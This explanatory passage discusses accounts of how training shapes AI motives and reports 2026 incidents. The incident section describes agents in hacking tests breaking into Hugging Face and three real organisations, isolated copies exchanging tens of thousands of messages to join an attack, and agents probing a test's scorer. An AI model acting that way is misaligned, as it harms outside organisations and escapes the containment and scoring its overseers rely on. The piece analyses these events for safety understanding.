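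They expect that much longer reinforcement learning could make the pretrained model less useful for predicting what training produces. Networks can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level starting from random weights, with no human characters to draw on. But they saw no sign that their account became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. The evidence comes partly from their own experience with Anthropic's models, which outsiders can't easily check.

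The behavioral selection model has a different gap, which its follow-up post acknowledges. Reflection, memory and communication between copies may change what an AI pursues after training has ended. The post suggests that reflection and deliberation might even be the main cause of AI motives, in which case a perfect account of training would still miss much of what determines them.

### The incidents of 2026

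In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Communication between copies played a large part in the incident, which was the most serious of the summer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

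These incidents show that capable models can take harmful actions their developers didn't intend. They make it hard to argue that unintended behaviour occurs only in small games or in models that researchers deliberately trained badly. However, the developers had asked these agents to hack as part of a test, but they hadn't asked them to attack those targets.

The agents' motive is less clear than their behaviour. METR judged that they mainly seemed to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. A fitness-seeker might want that, but so might a schemer that needed a good score or a kludge that had learned to look for the scorer. The agents may also have picked up the plan from one another's messages, in which case it came partly from the situation and not only from a lasting goal learned in training.

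Counting agents doesn't show how often training produces a stable unintended goal. Copies of a model share the same weights, so 700 agents running on one model would be only one result of training. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to train many models separately and test whether each pursues the same goal in different settings, including ones with no score to win. Brown and Young could do this with 108 small agents in mazes, but training a frontier model 108 times would be too expensive.
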